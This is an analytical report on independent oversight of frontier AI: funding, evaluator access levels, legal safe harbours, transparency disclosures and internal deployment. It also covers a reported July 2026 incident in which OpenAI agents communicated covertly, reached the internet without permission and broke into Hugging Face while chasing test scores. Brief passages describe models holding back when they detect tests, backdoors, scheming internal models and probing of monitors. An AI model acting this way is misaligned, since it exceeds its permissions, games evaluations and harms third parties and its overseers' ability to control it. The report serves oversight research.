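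OpenAI also argued that companies are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a great deal of computing power, while independent researchers can do as well or better at theory and at exploring unusual ideas. The costs of each kind of research partly support this. But if everyone accepted this division, outsiders would work on general theories and OpenAI's staff would do most of the research on OpenAI's models, which would suit the company better than it would suit anyone who wants to check its claims.

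Nvidia, by contrast, earns most of its money by selling chips to AI developers. It has good reason to want safe agents, since customers will buy more computing power if they trust what runs on it, but much less reason to pay for research that might support a slowdown. It restricts its donation to research on agents, which excludes some safety research in interpretability and theory. Nvidia will pay for computing time at British cloud companies that are already its partners, and some of the research will use its security software.

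The teams behind BOLD had already received grants, computing power and engineering help from Nvidia before the laboratory opened, according to the University of Oxford's *British Open-Ended Learning and Discovery Lab festival launches*. Even if Nvidia never interferes, a laboratory that plans its work around the donation may have to think about whether it will be renewed after five years. The laboratory would have more freedom if public funds could replace the donated computing time.

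Charities can pay for research that neither companies nor governments want. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences offered safety grants that could reach $5 million or more, with optional computing power (Griffin, *Schmidt Sciences Offers Up to $5M for Trustworthy AI Research*, 2026). Redwood Research, one of the two non-profits that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, about as much as the Alignment Project's entire first round. Coefficient Giving is a foundation that distributes money mainly for Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

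Future donations may depend much more on AI companies. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. His projection covers all charitable giving, and safety research might receive only a small part of it. But 1% would be $400 million a year, about eleven times the Alignment Project's first round.

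Stan concluded that independent scrutiny of AI was coming to depend on the value of the companies under scrutiny. An evaluator might find a serious fault in a company's main model shortly before the company goes public. If that scares investors, the evaluator's donors who hold shares in the company would lose money. Going public could also reduce this conflict of interest, because donors could then sell their shares, put the money elsewhere and no longer lose money when the company received a bad report. Researchers will therefore want to know whether a donor has promised money or shares, and when the donor can sell.

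Public money would not depend on share prices, but Brandi Geurkink, who heads the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, told Tech Brew that programmes such as NAIRR also need safeguards against interference by the governments that fund them. Public grants became harder for American researchers to get. NSF's total funding held steady in the 2025 fiscal year, but the agency made about 20% fewer new grants, and the success rate for applications in all fields fell from 26% to 19%, according to Allen and Taufer.

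## What outsiders can study with the access they get

Even with a grant and enough GPUs, a researcher depends on the developer of a closed model for any access beyond what paying customers get. She can inspect everything in an open-weight model, but it will be some months behind the best closed models.

### From public chat to white-box access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed practice up to December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators worked with the same products as the public. Only a few got early or deeper access, usually under confidential contracts.

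In the weakest form of black-box access, testers use the released model through a chat window with the company's filters on, and usage limits may prevent them from running enough queries for reliable statistics. Charnock and colleagues also class several much more useful arrangements as black-box. A company can give testers access before release, provide a version that has not been trained to refuse requests, show them the model's written reasoning, or turn off the filters.

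Grey-box access can include retraining the model on the tester's own examples. It also provides word probabilities, which can save a great deal of work. Suppose a model answers a dangerous request with "Sure" once in 100,000 attempts. A tester who sees the probabilities can find that rate with one query, while a tester who sees only the answers would need about 300,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing "Sure" even once.

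Researchers with white-box access to open-weight models have found harmful behaviour that they missed when they could only ask the models questions. This access helps most with backdoors, which are hidden triggers for behaviour the model otherwise never shows. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model as of January 2026.

Companies have reasons to limit access. Competitors could use the probabilities to work out a model's size and design, and a version without refusals would help an attacker who got hold of it. Supervising testers also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage most of these risks, for example by letting testers work through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers. A more ambitious method uses a secure enclave, a sealed area of a chip where testers can run their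 test on a company's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this, but Brundage and colleagues note that the trials used only small systems not in commercial use.

### What a negative result is worth

Suppose a university team wants to know whether a new model can break into a certain kind of server. It gives the model 300 attempts through the public interface, and all of them fail. If the model succeeds at a rate of r per attempt, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − r)³⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once r exceeds about 1%. The team can therefore be fairly confident that the success rate is under 1% for this version of the model, with these instructions and tools. But a lower rate might still be enough for an attacker. At 0.5%, someone who made 10,000 attempts would break in about 50 times.

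The model may also have the skill and fail for other reasons, which call for different kinds of access:

- It may have learned to refuse, or a filter may have blocked it. The team could check this with a version without refusals or filters.
- The team may have given it poor instructions or tools. Better ones take weeks to build. With grey-box access, the team could also train the model on examples of successful break-ins.
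- It may have recognised the test and held back. Its written reasoning might give this away, and its internal activity might do so even if the reasoning did not.

How much the result should reassure anyone depends on how often the test would miss a real ability. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model can break in, and m the chance that the test misses this ability. If the test never raises a false alarm, the probability after a negative result is

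pm / (pm + 1 − p).

With invented values for m, the formula gives:

| Test | Chance of missing the ability (m) | If p was 30% | If p was 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface, one week | 60% | 20% | 58% |
| Version without refusals, four weeks | 25% | 10% | 37% |
| The same, with retraining and internal activity | 10% | 4% | 19% |

Someone who already thought the model was probably dangerous should still think so after the public test. Real values of m are hard to estimate, but researchers can get some idea by training a hidden ability into an open-weight model and measuring how often testers find it.

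Researchers with the weakest access can show that a model is dangerous, because one successful break-in through the public interface is enough to establish the ability. They can rarely show that a model is safe, since that requires far more access.

### What counts as appropriate access

The EU has tried to set a standard with the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can sign as a way to meet their safety duties under the AI Act. The Code is voluntary, and the experts who led the drafting state in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed only about 5 to 15 developers would have these duties.

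Signatories promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, a word that the Code leaves rather open. It could mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each:

| Access level | What evaluators get | Standard in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, including a version without refusals, and basic information such as the model's standing instructions | Best practice | Minor updates and low-risk models |
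| AL2 | Grey-box access and a detailed account of how the company ran its own tests | State of the art | Large gains in capability |
| AL3 | White-box access and the company's full internal test reports | More innovative | Models whose release depends on the result |

They think companies could easily provide AL2. The matching is their own interpretation, and the EU's AI Office may disagree with it. The lowest standard, best practice, is also somewhat circular. It means what developers generally accept, so if they all give evaluators little access, the minimum stays low.

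The Code is more specific about time. Charnock and colleagues report that it treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about one week. In a week, testers can run the tests they already have but can seldom design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. During a longer evaluation, however, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one the evaluators tested.

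According to the encyclopaedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers can avoid outside evaluation before release if they show that the model is about as safe as one that already complies, or that they could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption gives governments another reason to pay for training evaluators.

After release, signatories must give an "adequate" number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. This would give a university team much better access than the public interface does. But the company sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, and the access comes too late to influence the release.

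The levels that Brundage and colleagues propose describe how far readers can rely on an auditor's conclusion. They cover the whole company as well as its models:

| Assurance level | Typical length | Access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, and some internal information | Abilities that take great skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
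| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, internal documents and staff interviews | Faults in areas they did not sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, with continuous monitoring | Sophisticated deception that corrupts the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Inspection of chips, records and buildings, some of it unannounced | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

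The university team's finding qualifies as AAL-1 if the company also gives the team several versions of the model and some internal information. At AAL-2, auditors would also repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought the two highest levels were not yet feasible. Some of them work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which stand to gain from more auditing but also know better than most how little evaluators usually see.

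The Alignment Project's normal maximum grant of £1 million would pay for an estimated two to four AAL-1 audits, if companies let the auditors in. Even a thorough audit of one model could give a false picture of the company, because developers run many versions at once, including internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The best-known version may behave better than the others.

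### How academics get access

Most academics never take part in an audit, but they can apply to programmes that offer free accounts, computing time or credits for using a model. Olga Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, examined the public terms of ten such programmes on 19 September 2026. AI companies ran six of them, and NAIRR was one of the other four. The programmes serve science in general, so their terms contain little about safety testing.

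*After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) reports that nine of the ten stated who could apply. Six did not state how long access would last, and seven reported no measure of whether recipients used it or what they achieved. Lavinda had expected to find many hidden requirements for applicants' institutions but found only three.

In eight or nine programmes, the terms left some doubt about whether a successful applicant could start work without further approval from the university. The count is a range because two separate AI-assisted readings of the terms gave different answers. The readings agreed on this item only slightly more often than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa was 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but they agreed completely about duration. The eight or nine include unclear cases, so the figure does not mean that most recipients run into an obstacle.

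An AI company awarded Lavinda's research group a workspace with 25 accounts, but the university required staff to consult the IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. Lavinda sent in a request and received an automatic ticket number. Eighteen days later, nobody had given a substantive answer. This is a single case, told by the applicant, so it can't show how common such delays are. But the most capable model at any given time typically keeps that position for only about seven weeks, and a safety researcher in the same situation would have lost more than a third of that time.

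Most credits and accounts also give access only to the ordinary service, so recipients can ask a closed model more questions but can't see any more of how it works. This access may even draw researchers away from models they could inspect. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) compared the funding of 104,226 scientific papers from 2018 to 2025 with the AI models they used or discussed. Authors who acknowledged credits from technology companies were 3.8 percentage points less likely to draw on an open-weight model than comparable authors without credits. Authors with only public funding were 5 points more likely to do so than those with no identified funding.

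One plausible reason is that researchers can spend credits only on the platform of the company that gave them, whereas a donated GPU can run any model they choose. But the category includes Amazon cloud credits, which can also pay for running an open-weight model. About half of the difference disappeared when Trišović and Sivaloganathan controlled for model size, because researchers with credits tended to use larger models. Among papers with complete data on authors' countries, the difference shrank to 1.1 points and was no longer statistically significant. Only 940 papers acknowledged credits, so the result is a reason to record what credits pay for, not proof that they influence research.

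### Testing without permission

Researchers can also test a model through an ordinary paid account, but they may lose their accounts if the company's abuse filters flag the tests as misuse. For example, to find out whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent, a researcher has to ask it, just as someone who wanted to make one would.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) documented that companies' terms of service forbade some safety research and let them close researchers' accounts without giving a reason or allowing an appeal. Companies could also take legal action. Not all of them enforced these terms strictly, but the risk may still deter a doctoral student whose thesis depends on one account. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that none of the seven leading developers studied offered comprehensive protection for outside research.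 In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow certain rules. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that companies had promised at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report faults.

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* now includes a safe harbour for independent evaluators. Signatories may not retaliate against them for testing a model or publishing what they find, either through legal action or by technical means such as blocking an account. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse customers' data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's procedure for reporting faults, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business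 days. That six-week delay is nearly as long as a leading model typically keeps its lead. The protection also appears to cover only evaluators the company has accepted, so someone who tests uninvited would still have to rely on the company's goodwill.

In January 2026 the security company HackerOne published standard protections for people who test AI systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). Any organisation can adopt them as a promise to researchers, but none is required to do so.

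American law offers less certainty. Copyright law forbids breaking digital locks except for security research, so a researcher who broke a model's encryption to look for bias would probably be liable. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the US Copyright Office acknowledged this gap in legal protection but did not grant an exemption. Federal anti-hacking law might also apply to such research.

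Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to protect good-faith testers who follow established practices. Limiting protection to these testers would make it harder for criminals to pose as researchers, and someone would still be liable if a careless test caused harm. It would also favour established organisations over an unknown graduate student who may have a good idea for an attack but no record of following such practices.

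### Open-weight models as a substitute

With an open-weight model, that student would have white-box access without asking anyone, and no company could suspend it. Attackers would have the same access, which is the main argument against publishing weights. For safety researchers, the main drawback is that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimates the lag at about four months, and the UK AI Security Institute estimated that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking tasks.

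Four months is about 17 weeks. If a leading model lasts seven weeks, the number of changes in that time is

17 / 7 ≈ 2.4.

By the time an open-weight model matches a closed one, two or three newer models have typically taken the lead. With a delay of seven months, or 30 weeks, the number is about four. These figures are rough because seven weeks is the median time a model stays in the lead, and there would be fewer changes if a few models stayed there much longer. They also exclude any time a company used its model internally before release.

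The time research takes adds to the lag between open-weight and closed models. If a student spends three months studying an open-weight model that is four months behind, her results will describe abilities that closed models reached seven months earlier. That may be too late to affect a release, but most academics have no prospect of ever getting white-box access to a closed model.

If an outside researcher finds a dangerous ability in an open-weight model, the finding should carry over fairly well to more capable closed models. For example, if the open-weight model can break into a server, closed models that do better on hacking tasks probably can too, although filters may stop the public versions. If the open-weight model fails, she learns little about the closed ones. Retraining and white-box access may convince her that it lacks the skill, but a closed model four months ahead may have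 acquired it.

Attacks are also easy to check. If a student finds a string of text that makes several open-weight models answer requests they would normally refuse, they can try it on a closed model through the public interface and know within minutes whether it works. Researchers using the Center for AI Safety's cluster developed their automatic attack on open-weight models and then used it against GPT-4.

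Findings about how often models misbehave are less likely to carry over to companies' own models. An open-weight model might deceive users in 5% of conversations, but that rate depends on how it was trained, and companies keep their training details secret. Researchers studying open-weight models also can't test the filters and monitoring that a company builds around its own models. If the strongest models are better at noticing tests, good behaviour in a test is less reassuring from them than from a weaker model.

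Methods fall in between. Suppose the student builds a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity. If it catches 95% of lies in a model with 8 billion parameters, 94% at 70 billion and 93% at 400 billion, and does so for models from three developers, it may well work on a closed model. If the figures are 95%, 85% and 70%, it is probably least reliable on the models that matter most. Either way, only the developer, or an evaluator it has given white-box access, can test the detector on the closed model, and the developer doesn't have to publish the result.

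## What companies do not disclose about their models

The developer of a closed model controls access to it and decides how much to publish about it. It may publish nothing about a model it has not released.

### What the Transparency Index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored leading AI companies on their disclosures since 2023. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), covers 13 companies. A company earns one point for each of 100 indicators on which it discloses enough information. Thirty-four indicators cover what went into a model, such as the sources of its training data and the computing power used. The other 66 cover the model itself, including its size and safety test results, and what happens after release, such as the rules for users and the model's effects on the economy.

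The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last place with 14. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and the French company Mistral 37.

The 2024 and 2025 scores are not strictly comparable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators and made several old ones stricter, so a company that published the same information in both years could lose points. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30%. In 2024, these reports had often contained information that was new to the public.

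The group of companies changed too. DeepSeek (32 points), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14) were new to the index. Without them, the 2025 average would have been

(13 × 40.69 − 32 − 26 − 14 − 14) / 9 ≈ 49,

so the newcomers account for about half of the fall. Five companies from the 2024 edition also dropped out, which makes even 58 and 49 an imperfect comparison. Better evidence of a real decline comes from companies that stopped publishing something. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used for training. In 2025 it did not, although it was still one of the three top scorers.

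Developers that released their models' weights did not always score well. The five open-weight developers averaged higher than the eight closed ones, but only because IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30. Researchers can inspect these three companies' models directly but learn little about how the companies made them.

None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. This gap is especially damaging for safety research because outsiders can't tell how much of a good result comes from memorization. Companies published many test results, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero on disclosure of basic facts about their models, such as size and architecture.

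The total score is only a rough guide to what safety researchers are missing, because disclosing energy use earns a company as many points as an outside test for dangerous abilities. The index also focuses on each company's flagship model, which outsiders can at least use.

### Models at work inside the company

Companies can begin using a model internally months before they release it, and some models are never released. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily disclosed examples of internal use. Anthropic's staff used Mythos widely during the later stages of its development, and OpenAI's researchers used Codex to find faults in the training of new versions of Codex.

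A model used inside a company before release may behave quite differently from the product that customers later buy. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that employees often use versions that comply with any request. Internal models may also have permission to change the company's code or start training runs. Because no customer needs a stable version, the company can keep retraining the model, so an assessment from January may no longer describe it in March. Outsiders also can't learn about an internal model from the complaints, press coverage and independent tests that a product on sale attracts.

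In April 2025 Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from Apollo Research, argued that companies would increasingly keep their best models to themselves:

1. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers an AI company has, so a model that can do their job is extremely useful inside the company.
2. Such a model helps to build its successor, so the company that is furthest ahead pulls further ahead.
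3. That company then has a reason to offer the public less, because it can gain more from using its best models than from selling access to them.
4. The most advanced models may therefore work only internally, perhaps for as long as they are in service, and outsiders cannot judge their risks from the models on the market.

Stix and colleagues feared two outcomes most. A company might unknowingly let a model that secretly pursues its own goals do AI research, even safety research, where it could gain resources unnoticed. A company might also gain enough economic and political power to disrupt democratic institutions before anyone outside noticed.

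The third step has proved only partly correct. AI companies need income, and in late 2026 they were still releasing strong models within weeks of one another. But Anthropic initially restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, and the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Stix and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that they had little direct evidence, and they relied partly on forecasts by company leaders, who have an incentive to sound close to a breakthrough.

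They recommended that companies test models for secret scheming before using them internally, limit who may use them, set up internal oversight bodies, and plan for emergencies with governments. Companies would also share information with selected staff and government agencies. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a paper for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, worked out what that information could be:

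- **Capabilities:** how the internal model is related to public ones, how well it does on tests of programming and AI research, and what share of the company's internal use of AI it accounts for.
- **Use:** what tasks it does, how long it works without human guidance, and how many of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safeguards:** how the company monitors the model, and whether it has tried to make the model fool the monitors.
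- **Governance:** which uses are forbidden, roughly how many employees have access, and what the company will do if the model behaves worryingly.

Companies would update the test results after every major internal change, or every 90 days if that came sooner. The public would get summaries, while regulators and trusted outsiders would see more sensitive details in confidence.

Even a short public summary would help researchers who work on open-weight models. If a company disclosed that an internal model was far better at hacking than any model on the market, the researchers would know not to be reassured when an open-weight model failed at hacking, though they would have to trust the company's claim.

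### What the law requires about unreleased models

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both explicitly cover internal use. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and RAISE is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal news service Mondaq. The table draws mainly on Kwon and Casper's comparison, which describes the rules as of January 2026, and on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the state's guidance on where to send reports.

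| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What large developers report about internal use | A summary of their own assessments of catastrophic risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose | A similar summary every three months | Mainly a general policy for managing risk, with detailed tests only for models they release |
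| Who receives it | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New York State | The EU's AI Office |
| What the public sees | None of the summaries | None of the summaries | None of the reports to regulators |
| An important gap | The state has no independent way to verify the summaries | The state registers developers but not their internal models | The company decides which changes are significant enough to require a new assessment |

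Suppose a company in California begins using a new model internally on 1 February and releases it on 1 July. The state should receive a summary of the company's risk assessment by about the end of April. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains that the company must publish a report on the model's abilities and risks before the release. Outside researchers might therefore hear of the model only at the end of June, five months after the company began using it.

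The summary may also omit much of what they want to know. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A company need not mention that its model often misreports its own actions unless it thinks this could lead to such an incident.

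Companies must report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. New York allows 72 hours. CalMatters (2025) notes that nobody can obtain California's incident reports through a public records request. The state shares them with legislators and the governor, sometimes with trade secrets removed. From 2027, it will also publish its own report on the incidents.

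The EU rules are less clear about internal use. The AI Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market or into service, but its definition of putting a system into service includes the developer's own use. A company whose model writes most of its code could call that use either research or ordinary business. The Code of Practice partly addresses this by asking signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts in the United States and the EU. They thought officials could in most cases read "deploy" to include internal use, though companies may read it differently.

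All three sets of rules rely heavily on what companies report about themselves. Kwon and Casper contrast this with other dangerous industries. American nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit trial plans before they start. The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself, but officials can hardly request a model they don't know exists.

### Which reasons for secrecy apply to whom

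Most of the companies' reasons for secrecy are good arguments against publishing everything and much weaker arguments against a confidential report.

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without its safeguards, so a company has good reason to keep the weights on its own servers. But nothing on Charnock and colleagues' list requires the company to hand over the weights. A description of how the company protects them would help a thief, and a regulator that stored such descriptions from every company would become a target. Officials could avoid this by reading the most sensitive documents at each company's offices.

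Companies also want to protect trade secrets, such as a training method that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. A government can bind its officials to secrecy, and the Californian law requires officials to consider trade secrets before passing on a report, according to Counsel Stack's copy. Vetted researchers are a harder case because they may later work for a competitor. Kevin Klyman, one of the researchers behind the Transparency Index, took a job at Google in October 2025. He left the project after the scores were final, and the index mostly uses information that companies make public. But a researcher who had studied a company's secret training methods would still know them after moving to a competitor. A waiting period between such jobs would reduce the risk, but fewer people would then want to do the research.

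Openness can also speed up the race between companies. If one announced that it had moved much of its computing power to an internal model, its competitors might feel compelled to do the same. Withholding exact figures from the public may therefore make everyone safer. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing only rough figures, or giving the exact ones to regulators.

The same is true of some details about safeguards. An attacker who knows how a company monitors its models can look for ways around the monitoring, and a model that has read about the monitoring might do the same. Yet outside testers need these details to find weaknesses. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. Anthropic and OpenAI also strengthened their safeguards after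 government testers in Britain and the United States examined non-public versions of their filters.

A company may be embarrassed by how much it lets its models do without supervision, and it has more reason to hide this from regulators than from anyone else because they can fine it or take it to court. Charnock and colleagues admit that confidentiality can't remove this worry. The worry helps explain why companies disclose so little, but it is hardly a good reason for governments to allow it.

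Confidential disclosure to regulators or vetted researchers may prevent harm, but it would help open research only if they published their conclusions. Otherwise, a university researcher without clearance would know no more than before.

### Who learned what about the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was an unusually open case, with published accounts from the victim, the developer and outside investigators. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, give most of the dates:

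| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security staff began to deal with a related fault. The leaders responsible did not know how much the agents were communicating. |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face was at its height. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in. |
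| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacted Hugging Face to find out whether its own data was affected. |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public. |
| 29 July | METR and Redwood Research agreed terms with OpenAI and began their investigation. |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood published theirs. |

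Almost eight weeks passed between the first warning signs inside OpenAI and its announcement. Deliberate secrecy explains only part of the delay, because for most of that time the people who could have told the public did not understand what was happening. A confidential summary for California at the end of June would probably have left out the problem for the same reason. A regulator who had asked how OpenAI monitored its agents, as Charnock and colleagues propose, might have had a better chance of spotting the danger. Forlini reports that the monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test.

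The public heard of the break-in on 16 July because the victim was another company, which had its own server records and was free to publish. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's systems, outsiders would have had no independent evidence. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret".

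### What METR and Redwood could and could not check

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in detail. The three investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. By the end, they had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including their unedited written reasoning. OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data.

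Before their last visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a selection may leave out agents whose part was less obvious. OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the main communication channel. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that their data covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages.

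By late August, METR and Redwood had corrected an important part of OpenAI's first statement, which explained the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to a test. They found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. A company that believed the first explanation might only guard its answers better, which would not address the real cause of the attack. OpenAI's report, which drew partly on the outside investigation, also described the agents' heavy focus on scoring.

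OpenAI had encrypted the main model and said that its own researchers could not access it either, so the investigators could not run it or test whether it would do the same under different instructions. Their terms of reference did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, so OpenAI's explanation that training had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating remains unchecked. That explanation may be the most useful part of OpenAI's account for other developers who want to avoid a similar incident.

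The terms also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first warning signs in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication. They could check at least one fact against an independent source, Hugging Face's statement that it had cut the agents off on 13 July, and the transcripts agreed with it.

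METR and Redwood had so much material that they had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They warned that these agents had made mistakes that took time to find, and that other mistakes had probably gone unnoticed. A second team could look for such mistakes if it had the same transcripts, but other researchers received only what OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood to publish. OpenAI could remove any non-public information and limited them to quoting thirty passages of the agents' reasoning, although their private report to the company quoted over a hundred. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the removals noted in the report.

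METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in a serious incident and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack on Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents", but the article does not explain how he arrived at that number.

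Bonta has also struggled to get answers, although he has legal powers that METR and Redwood lack. His office subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued the company on 16 November, accusing it of endangering the public by testing dangerous models without proper safeguards. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his office's complaint that the full scope of the problem remained unknown because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions. OpenAI replied that it had been transparent, was sharing information with the attorney general and was being singled out for a problem that every major AI company had found. If the case continues, the court may order OpenAI to hand over records about its safeguards and training that METR and Redwood's terms did not cover, but it could also seal those records to protect trade secrets.

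## State secrecy and the precedent of cryptography

A court can order OpenAI to hand over records, but it will rarely force a government to reveal classified work. Governments adapt AI for their armed forces and intelligence agencies, instruct private developers, and test companies' models in classified settings. The public knows a little about each of these activities in the United States and less about those in China.

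### What the public knows about the United States and China

In 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop military uses of their models. The contracts are public, but outsiders know little about the adapted models. Some of the evidence about China comes from its own researchers. Reuters reported in November 2024 that a group including members of the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science had adapted an early version of Meta's downloadable Llama model to gather intelligence and support operational decisions. Outsiders learned of this tool because the group had written a paper about it.

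The US government also began to direct AI companies more openly in October 2026. President Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which is to consult companies, consumers and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that the force will not be a research laboratory and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due in February 2027. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) adds that the force told AI laboratories to report incidents. If those reports go to an intelligence chief, the public may see few of them.

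A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Outsiders can only infer how often officials use it on AI developers. An American official told Reuters in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek was helping China's military, but the public has not seen the evidence.

CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide for testing in classified environments, as Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports. Chinese regulators require a security assessment before a company offers a chatbot to the public, mainly to control the chatbot's output. There is little public evidence on whether any Chinese agency also runs classified tests for dangerous abilities.

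Neither government is publicly known to have trained its own frontier model. A state would find it hard to hide such a project completely, because training would require a huge number of chips and a data centre that satellites can photograph. Adapting a company's finished model takes far less equipment and might leave no visible trace. The lack of public evidence is therefore a better argument against a secret state-built frontier model than against secret adaptations.

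### The exclusion of national security from AI law

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems that someone sells or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. The exclusion covers any type of organisation, including private contractors as well as armies. The reasons given in the Act's *Recital 24* are that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member countries and that international law already governs military action.

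The Act exempts only systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same system to hospitals and to a defence ministry, the Act still applies, because the system also has a civilian purpose. A separate version built for the ministry alone falls outside the Act. That version would come under the Act if the police later used it for ordinary law enforcement, but a regulator could hardly enforce this without knowing that the version existed.

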